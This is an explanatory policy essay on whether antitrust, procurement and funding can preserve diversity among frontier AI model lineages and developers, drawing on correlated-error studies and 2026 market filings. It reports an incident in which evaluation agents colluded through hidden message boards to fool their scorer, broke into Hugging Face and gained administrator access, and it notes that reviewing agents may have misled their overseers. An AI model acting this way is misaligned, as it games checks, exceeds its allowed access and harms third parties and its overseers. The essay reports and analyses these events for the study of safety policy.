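# Policy levers for preserving diversity among frontier AI models and developers

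## What is diversity among frontier AI models, and what is it meant to guard against?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of organisations, called frontier developers, train these models, and everyone else builds on what they sell or give away. Diversity among frontier models is the extent to which they differ in ways that keep a defect in one from also appearing in the rest. The opposite is a monoculture, in which most users or institutions depend on one model or on closely related models. Computer scientists borrowed the word from farming, where one pest can destroy a whole crop if every field is planted with the same variety.

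Antitrust action, government purchasing and public funding could all keep more models in existence. Whether that improves safety depends on how a model acquires its defects and how many other models would acquire the same ones.

### How one model becomes many copies

Developers make a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next. This produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An OpenAI technical report describes this later training as the stage "where much of a model's behavior is shaped".

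The developer then copies the finished weights to many machines, and each running copy handles its own conversation or task. A copy that is given tools, such as a command line, and left to work through a task alone is called an agent. The copies receive different inputs, and there is a little randomness in each answer, but they all run on the same weights. A pretrained base model and every model fine-tuned or copied from it form a lineage.

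Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. It can arise without any mistake that a reviewer would spot. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and cheating sometimes does, so training can produce a model that pursues a high score by any available means, which engineers call reward hacking. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, so every copy has it. A thousand employees have had different upbringings, so a temptation that works on one of them will fail on most of the others, but there is no such reason to expect a thousand copies of one model to differ.

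### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It started tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate each one from the internet and from the others. Some of the exercises had no solution. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared software store, and many then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

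OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a single internal research model, and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The board's users were a little more mixed. A search for them returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

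OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. The company had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration among agents. During one training run that fed into the model, elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more frequent, and training then reinforced the cheating. The agents later met the same trigger in hundreds of places at once. Of the exercises they discussed on the board, 93% belonged to a set of 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

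This is good evidence that copies share a tendency, but weaker evidence that they all act on it, since most of the agents OpenAI started never reached the board. Some of the 700 also joined because other agents asked them to, and OpenAI lists the adoption of other agents' goals among the causes. Goals can spread between models in this way too, as apparently happened when GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part on a board that agents of the internal model had set up. To conclude from the 95% figure that GPT-5.6 Sol is the sounder model, one would also need to know how many agents of each model OpenAI started.

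By July 23, according to its technical report, OpenAI had shut down all work that used the family of internal models. On July 25 it stopped training and running the model at issue and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down another version that had since been found. It could do this because only a few of its own staff used the model. If a country's hospitals and tax offices all ran on one family of models, a similar problem would force it to choose between a model it had reason to distrust and no model.

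### Companies, lineages and technical approaches

A policy can keep companies separate without keeping their models separate, and it can keep models separate without preserving much difference between them.

Diversity of companies means that several separately owned and managed organisations develop or sell frontier models. This protects customers against a bankruptcy, a reckless board, a price rise, or government pressure on one firm. It protects them against a hidden flaw in a model only if the companies' models differ, and they may not. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two, and a regulator who only counted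 sellers would have missed the similarity.

Diversity of lineages means that models descend from separately pretrained bases. One company can own several lineages, and ten companies can share one by fine-tuning the same open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Separate lineages protect against a flaw that entered while a developer was training one particular base. Models within a lineage may or may not share a flaw, depending on when it entered. OpenAI describes a further event on July 19, in which agents running another internal model gained administrator access to its systems. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next release, but OpenAI stresses that the two were fine-tuned differently. The distinction is fair for habits that reinforcement learning instils late. It is less reassuring about anything the model picked up in pretraining, because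 every descendant starts from the same pretrained base.

Diversity of technical approach means that models differ in network design, training data or fine-tuning method. Current frontier models seem to have little of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026) suggests three reasons why models from rival companies might make similar mistakes. They learn from much the same internet text, their makers fine-tune them on human feedback in similar ways, and they all use the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. Spiro's data cannot show which of these matters most. According to a footnote in METR's account, people have reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents too. The habit may therefore come from the way the industry now trains agents, in which case a second company or a second lineage would have been little protection.

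### Why a shared cause outweighs a larger number

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for systems with several backups. Suppose that each lineage fails with probability p, and that a share b of those failures has a cause common to all lineages. Then all n lineages fail together with a probability of about

bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

The first term is the chance that the common cause strikes and takes every lineage with it. The second is the chance that all n fail separately, each for reasons of its own. (The "about" covers a small overlap between the two.)

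If three model lineages each fail 10% of the time and their failures are fully independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If 30% of each lineage's failures come from a cause they all share, all three fail together about 3% of the time, which is thirty times as often, and adding a fourth lineage barely changes that.

| Lineages | No shared cause | 1% shared | 10% shared | 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
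| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 3.00% |

Adding a second lineage reduces the risk substantially in every column. With no shared cause, each further lineage cuts the risk tenfold. With a shared cause, the risk cannot fall below bp however many lineages a government funds. Even when b is only 1%, the risk with three lineages doubles. A fourth lineage that differs in kind might lower b, and that would make it worth adding.

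The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or b for misalignment. The formula assumes that a common cause affects every lineage, though a real one might affect only two out of four. It also covers only the case where all lineages fail together. Where one failure is enough for disaster, each extra lineage adds risk, which is the basis of the argument for consolidation.

Separate origins do not guarantee a small b. Software engineers have seen independently written programs fail on the same inputs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) trace the sources of shared errors in a much simpler setting, programs that learn from examples to sort cases into two classes. Some errors come from the data. If the training examples happen to include no member of some rare group, every program trained on them is likely to get that group wrong, and retraining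 with new random settings will not help. Other errors come from the randomness of training, and retraining does help with these. When each of k programs learns from its own independent sample, the chance that all of them err on a given case is the chance that one errs, raised to the power k, as in the "no shared cause" column. In the worst case, though, a developer may need more independent data to push joint failure below a target, in an amount that grows with the logarithm of one over the target.

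Two-way classifiers are very different from frontier models, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to frontier models. But if the distinction carries over, a model from a new developer that pretrains on the same text as everyone else is more like the result of another training run on the same data than like a model trained on an independent sample.

### What studies of correlated errors have found

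The best evidence on shared flaws comes from ordinary mistakes on tests. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard that Stanford runs. Two models may often agree simply because both are often right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly offer ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The researchers also found correlated errors when 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job.

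Kim and colleagues then looked for what raises the agreement. Two models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions but only 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added nearly 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The small company effect on Helm weakens the case for relying on separate ownership to supply diversity.

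Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result by another method. Their measure, CAPA, takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies, and divides the result by one minus that expected agreement. Zero means no more agreement than independence would produce, and one means complete agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models assign to each option as well as their final choice. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band, so that similarities within a company's own model family would not inflate the result. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The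 trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and preliminary results for Mamba, which is not a transformer, suggested that changing the architecture alone may not add much diversity.

Similar mistakes also weaken supervision, because developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. Goel and colleagues found that nine models acting as judges all gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. In July, METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, because the transcripts were so long. METR reports that the analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent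 under review, and it could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already settled. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. I would discount this figure more than the others because every model's error on a question depends on the same outcome, so an event that few people expected pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the models were developed independently. The human range also comes from earlier work on crowds, not from the same 568 questions.

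All these results depend on a decision about how much agreement to expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both earlier studies, one of which Garg co-wrote. They object that the earlier baselines account for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. Two unrelated models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than their accuracies predict. When Jo and colleagues added a difficulty value for each question, using a standard model from educational testing, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

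Their second experiment supports the opposite conclusion. The method infers the difficulty of questions from which ones the models get wrong. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated, which is hard to believe of one company's products. As they added other companies' models, the correlation reappeared. The method can't distinguish a mistake that every model in the sample has learned from a hard question, so monoculture is hardest to measure where it is most complete. Jo and colleagues also prove that a rich enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Goel and colleagues judged difficulty a minor factor because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, but that check is inconclusive if difficulty and shared error are so hard to tell apart.

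The dispute matters less for safety than it first appears to. In the formula, a question too hard for every model is a common cause, and someone relying on three models gets three wrong answers whatever the reason. The baseline does matter for choosing a remedy, because more lineages of equal ability will not help if models fail together on hard problems, but a model that learned differently might help if the others learned the same error. The studies show that separately built models can share blind spots on test questions, but none measures misalignment, and all use models well behind today's frontier. It is conjecture that such models would also share aims.

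### The case against worrying about monoculture

Some of the worry about algorithmic monoculture may rest on a loose analogy with crops. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the usual objections to it, mainly for hiring, and find most of them unconvincing. The best known is that if all employers use one algorithm, the applicants it rejects will be rejected everywhere. A simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to support this objection. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random.

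Hedden and Raghavan reply that interviews matter little unless they change who gets hired, and that the number of jobs is fixed. If two firms hire from three candidates, each choosing its favourite among those still available, a given candidate has a one in three chance of ending up jobless whether the firms share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs). A single algorithm also makes bias easier to find and correct, because outcomes trace back to one ranking.

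The argument from fixed numbers does not carry over to misalignment. When one applicant is rejected, another gets the job, but the number of harmful AI failures is not fixed, and if every model fails at once, nobody gains what the victims lose. Hedden and Raghavan themselves describe a case in which monoculture does worse, where every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, though not always the same group. Using a single algorithm is then certain to shut some group out, which a mixture might avoid. Anyone who suspects that each frontier model has a different serious, hidden flaw is in much the same position.

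Their point about detection carries over better. If everyone uses one model, inspectors have only one to check, and a repair reaches every user. It took OpenAI until July 29 to find every version of a single family inside its own company, and finding a flaw across five companies' models would presumably take longer. How much this advantage matters depends on whether inspectors can find the flaw at all.

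The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about information. Several different algorithms, each about as good as the single one that would replace them, give better results in combination because their errors partly cancel. They reply that a monoculture can have this benefit too if everyone uses one ensemble of all the algorithms, although they doubt this is practicable. Somebody also has to have built the different algorithms, and kept them different, before anyone can combine them.

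## How many independent frontier developers are there, and what pushes the number down?

Very few organisations can build the different models that such a combination would need. The count in late 2026 ranges from one to eight or more, depending on the test for being "near the frontier".

Three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pass a strict test for frontier developers: each has pretrained a model that contends for first place in general ability. All three are American-owned, though Google DeepMind is based in London. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, named the same three as makers of the most capable models. The order among them still changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic fell behind OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked several of its models.

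Under a looser test, a company only has to pretrain large general-purpose models itself and have the money to continue. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, listed six such companies in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, brings the American total to seven. Adding China's DeepSeek, whose products Corrigan judged comparable to American ones and cheaper, makes at least eight, because DeepSeek is only the best known of several Chinese developers.

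Resilience also depends on whether a developer can train its next model without buying computing from a competitor. Of the three leaders, only Google clearly can, because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud. Anthropic rents computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that close to half of the $34 billion in costs on an OpenAI income statement went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors.

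| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model contends for first place | 3 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | 0 |
| Pretrains large general models and can pay for the next | 7 (the three above, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI) | At least 1 (DeepSeek) |
| Contends for first place without depending on rivals for computing | 1 (Google) | 0 |

The table counts companies, but the number of separate model lineages could be higher or lower. Outsiders can rarely tell, because by 2023 OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the size and architecture of their best models.

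### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Pretraining costs the same however much the model is used, so the developer with the most customers needs to recover the least from each. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion. A developer with 100 million customers must recover $100 from each, while a rival with 10 million must recover $1,000. The rival can charge more, lose money, or build a cheaper and probably weaker model.

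Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They warned that such estimates usually leave out the trial runs that a developer needs to find a design that works. Sums have since grown enormously. Anthropic's contractual obligations, which cover running its models as well as training them, had reached $895.4 billion by early November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. (An S-1 is the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public.)

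Money alone does not secure chips, data centres or electricity, because large buyers reserve capacity years ahead. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services through April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. That will come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to the IPO filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

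Computing capacity that a company has not reserved in advance is expensive even for a leading developer. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term rentals. A newcomer without revenue has no obvious way to sign long-term contracts that reserve capacity, and would struggle to pay short-term prices.

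Experienced staff are scarce too. Training an engineer to build frontier models takes years, so higher pay cannot quickly increase the supply. Vipra and Korinek concluded that a new company must hire some of its people from the leaders. A first funding round of $100 million or $200 million can be a way for investors to secure a small team of five to ten top researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta makes them an offer, according to *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

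Revenue from one model helps pay for the next training run. Anthropic took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its total for 2023 to 2025, according to figures in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. A company whose model falls behind loses customers and has less to spend on catching up. Corrigan, drawing on the economics of innovation, notes that research spending tends to rise with competition up to a point and then fall, because intense competition reduces the profits that fund it. A government that split the same sales among many more developers might therefore get more companies but fewer frontier models.

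AI systems that help build their successors could strengthen this cycle considerably. In Thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's business plan depends on such systems, and Anthropic concedes that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Vipra and Korinek raised this possibility in 2023. They expected that if models could improve themselves even a little, only companies that invested still more could keep an early lead.

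### Has the market become a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second network under the same street adds cost but little benefit. Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. Fixed costs are high, each additional answer costs little, and one model can serve many industries with small adjustments. Early entrants also hold the staff, data and chips that later ones need. They noted that a single producer would be best on cost alone, because several companies training large models for the same tasks duplicate the expense.

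They expected one firm or a small number at the frontier, with lively competition behind it, where talent and computing are easier to get. Three years later, the market looks roughly like that. The evidence fits less well with the stronger claim that costs push the number of frontier firms down to one. OpenAI was the clear market leader in mid-2023, yet Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and no leader has driven the others out.

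One reason may be that the market grew quickly enough for several companies to spread their fixed costs. Another is that serving customers may cost more than the argument assumed. If each new customer needs more chips, a large company's advantage over a medium-sized one shrinks. Anthropic's spending on computing is consistent with this, although the reported totals do not separate training from serving customers.

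Investors have also hidden some of the pressure toward fewer developers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its S-1, by thezvi's count, and still held $131 billion of it. Companies with that much cash can coexist for years in a market whose revenue would not support them all. The natural-monopoly argument will be tested more severely if investors become less generous, so a government should not take three leaders today as evidence that there will be three in 2030.

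Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reached a similar forecast through different reasoning in *Old Moats for New Models*. They doubted that patents or secrecy could keep competitors out for long, because knowledge of how to build models spreads. But they argued that established firms control the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from an invention. Here these are mainly computing, private data and experience running a service. They argued that this control lets established firms confine newcomers to building applications on top of other companies' models, as happened with smartphones.

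Under this account, we would expect several developers that depend on a few owners of computing power. This fits 2026 better than the comparison with water pipes does. Anthropic, founded in 2021, reached the frontier, but with money and computing power from larger companies that also compete with it.

If training costs were the whole problem, a government could add a developer only by paying for its training runs indefinitely. If the obstacle is access to computing, a government might add one at lower cost through rules or public spending that open up that access. Both obstacles are real, and the sums above suggest that access would not be enough without a great deal of money.

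### Rivals that own and supply one another

In 2023, the two leading start-ups each had one main backer among the large technology companies. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Google had invested in Anthropic and was its preferred cloud provider. These ties have since multiplied, and Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19, 2026 revealed many of them.

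Amazon now owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon invested $4 billion in each of 2023 and 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, mostly through notes that it can exchange for shares (Infobae, *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic*, 2026). Exchanging all the notes would raise its stake to 23.8%. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) values the two companies' holdings at more than $300 billion at the offering price of $83 a share.

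Seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public sale. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Microsoft thus holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and several younger companies.

| Company | Stakes in other developers | Computing it supplies |
|---|---|---|
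| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic | At least $110 billion to Anthropic, through April 2036 |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic, including $10 billion of shares bought at the offering | Up to $114.5 billion to Anthropic, through 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI; part of the $26 billion purchase of Anthropic shares | OpenAI's largest supplier; also supplies Anthropic |
| Nvidia | $10 billion of Anthropic shares; $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence; part of a $1 billion round for Flapping Airplanes | Chips, including those Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI |
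| SpaceXAI | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion to Anthropic, into 2029 |

None of this gives the giants control of Anthropic. Its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of the board. Amazon has no board seat or board observer.

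Contracts probably limit a developer's independence more than shareholdings do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, and their clouds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A company that depends on its competitors for both supplies and sales has reason to avoid a quarrel with them, whatever its voting rules.

Owning non-voting shares in several companies does not spread flaws between their models, so these ties do little to raise the chance that all models are misaligned in the same way. They do make it more likely that several companies fail together, because a successful attack on one large cloud, a long power failure or a government order to the cloud's owner could interrupt several developers at once. On the other hand, there might be fewer developers without the suppliers' money, since chip makers have an interest in having several large customers.

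One company's filings also cannot reveal the whole network. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings its partners made in 2026 and found eighteen ties, but Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, but its prospectus does not name Akamai.

### New research companies

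While the top of the market has stayed at three, many new companies have started below it. Investors call them neolabs, meaning start-ups that put long-term research ahead of early sales. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that The Economist counted 29 founded in two years, with $23 billion raised between them. Fewer than 35% (at most ten) had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. The total depends on the definition. An investor's survey in September 2026 covered ten companies whose latest large rounds came to about $11.6 billion, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

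Former senior staff of the leading developers founded the best-funded startups. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and it has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a service for fine-tuning models. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop in December 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page. The shortage of staff that protects the leading developers therefore also helps their senior researchers raise money to start their own companies.

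The neolabs' $23 billion is a large sum for companies without products, but small next to what the leaders spend. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together made $201.9 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company filings behind AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. Not all of that was for AI, but at that rate the four companies spend $23 billion in less than eleven days. The neolabs' money would cover Anthropic's full monthly bill from SpaceXAI for about seven months.

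Most neolabs therefore cannot outspend the leaders on the leaders' own method, and some do not intend to. Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026 and a further $1 billion later in the year, wants to train models with far less data and computing. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes a large group of researchers who believe that today's approach has reached a dead end, a view that the top companies dispute. If a much cheaper method worked, fixed costs would fall and more developers could afford to compete. The leaders could adopt the method too, and might do so quickly if Azoulay and colleagues are right to doubt that secrecy protects anyone for long. There are now many neolabs, but as far as outsiders can tell, none has yet added a lineage at the frontier.

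## Can antitrust law keep frontier developers separate?

Governments can use antitrust law to stop the three leading developers from merging, and perhaps from buying neolabs before they reach the frontier, but they can do little with it to create a fourth leader. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and forbids building a monopoly by improper means. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and injured customers can all bring cases.

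### Mergers

Merger review works best against a merger between leading developers, which nobody has proposed. If OpenAI tried to buy Anthropic, the number of companies contending for first place would fall from three to two, and regulators would almost certainly sue. But American courts let a company buy a failing rival if the rival cannot pay its debts or reorganise in bankruptcy, and has tried and failed to find a less harmful buyer. If investors lose patience and a leading developer runs out of money, another leader could lawfully buy it under this exception.

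None of the well-known AI deals of 2026 put two frontier developers under one owner. SpaceX combined with xAI and bought the coding-tool maker Cursor, and Nvidia moved to buy Hugging Face. To challenge deals like these, a regulator would have to show that the buyer could use its purchase against other companies. SpaceX has a reason to steer Cursor's users toward its own Grok models, and Nvidia might make Hugging Face less convenient for models that run on other companies' chips. Independent developers would lose some customers in either case, but neither move would directly remove a lineage.

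Regulators also measure harm in a way that does little to protect diversity. They worry most about a merger when the two products are close substitutes, because the threat of customers switching between them keeps prices down. Two models that do the same things equally well therefore get the most protection. A leader could probably buy a neolab with an unusual training method and few customers without much trouble, because the neolab takes few sales from its rivals. Yet losing that neolab might reduce diversity more than merging two developers with similar models.

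The European Commission has partly addressed this problem. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, it made DuPont sell much of its pesticide business, together with its worldwide research organisation, because it expected the merged company to develop fewer new products. A regulator could treat a pretraining team the way the Commission treated that research organisation. The Commission has since rewritten its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), but it has not yet applied the Dow-DuPont reasoning to a frontier developer.

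American enforcers now prefer promises about conduct to blocking deals or breaking up companies. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes how Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery for $110 billion after the Justice Department declined to object. Twelve states sued, then settled after Paramount agreed to release 30 films a year in cinemas, with financial penalties for falling short, and to give CBS and CNN an independent editorial board made up only of journalists. A similar settlement could require the buyer of an AI developer to keep pretraining a separate model, but checking that two models are really separate is much harder than counting films.

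### Minority stakes, and deals that hire a rival's staff

The Clayton Act covers purchases of some of a company's shares as well as all of them, so it can apply to the stakes that cloud companies hold in AI developers. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on a year-long study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The investors had obtained rights to be consulted and to share in revenue, and the developers had promised to spend much of the money on the investors' clouds. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing and engineers, raise the cost of changing cloud provider, and give the investors sensitive technical information that others lack. An investor that learns how its partner trains models while building its own may copy its partner's methods, which would reduce diversity as well as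 competition. The staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

British regulators looked at the same partnerships and found that they mostly lacked the power to act. In 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small. In 2025, it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never taken control, so there was no new merger to review.

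Some companies have absorbed a rival without buying any of it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its technology. Inflection had pretrained its own large models. The CMA closed this loophole in Britain by ruling that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, so hiring them can count as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had too few users for its loss to weaken competition. That was a reasonable application of competition law. Inflection afterwards stopped trying to build next-generation models, which ended one of the few independent model lineages near the frontier.

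### Distribution, separation and equal access

Antitrust cases can also keep a leading developer from shutting rivals out of the distribution channels that reach customers, whose payments fund the next training run. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. His September 2025 remedy let Google keep its Chrome browser but barred exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini AI app. It also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google can still pay for placement under non-exclusive deals. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

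The Gemini provision is useful because Mehta applied it before Google had come to dominate the chatbot market. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can offer phone makers their own apps, and smaller developers can at least try. Mayer Brown reports that enforcers in the United States, the European Union and Britain are also targeting the bundling of AI with other products.

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman go further, proposing to apply two old rules for railways and utilities to the AI industry. A non-discrimination rule would require the owner of a cloud or chip business to serve all developers on equal terms. Structural separation would bar the owner from competing with its customers. Congress imposed a similar rule in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, partly to protect independent coal mines.

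Equal access looks more promising than separation for keeping lineages alive, because a neolab with enough money could rent computing on the same terms as a leader. Separation might backfire, since splitting Google's cloud from its AI laboratory would increase the number of leaders that depend on other companies for computing from two to three. Separation might also cut off the cloud companies' investment in developers such as Anthropic.

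Courts are unlikely to impose separation. In September 2026 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had found that it held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. She instead ordered changes in its conduct and six years of monitoring, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Since two judges have declined to break up a proven monopolist, a separation rule for AI would probably have to come from Congress.

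### Could a merger law count lineages?

Even if governments used them well, all of these tools together would not stop two fierce rivals from training near-identical models on the same text. In the formula for joint failure, antitrust law can raise n, the number of lineages, or keep it from falling. It hardly affects b, the share of failures with a common cause, except in the rare case where companies agree on their methods. Regulators have some reason to count variety that customers can see and reward, but a misaligned aim that nobody has noticed has no effect on sales.

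Legislators have written aims besides competition into merger law before. British ministers can intervene in a merger that threatens to leave too few different owners of news media. When Paramount bought Warner, it gave Britain's culture secretary binding assurances that included the editorial independence of Channel 5 News. With Parliament's approval, ministers can add new grounds for intervening, as they did for financial stability in 2008 and public health emergencies in 2020. They could add the loss of an independent model lineage in the same way, without a new act. Since 2010, American regulators have had to consider whether a bank merger would endanger financial stability, a concern closely related to correlated failure among AI models.

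A ground like this would need a workable definition of an independent lineage, and it would give ministers one more way to favour friendly companies. It would also apply only to deals. If a developer decides that pretraining is too expensive and starts fine-tuning a rival's open-weight model, its lineage ends without a transaction for a regulator to review.

### The request for a waiver

The main antitrust argument of 2026 was about what competitors may agree to do together. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and that the Hugging Face incident suggested a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He said he wanted time for safety work, not a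 halt to training.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators and give them employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The third step would be an understanding with authoritarian governments. The second step raises a problem under the Sherman Act because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, Amodei suggested that companies might limit the computing used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

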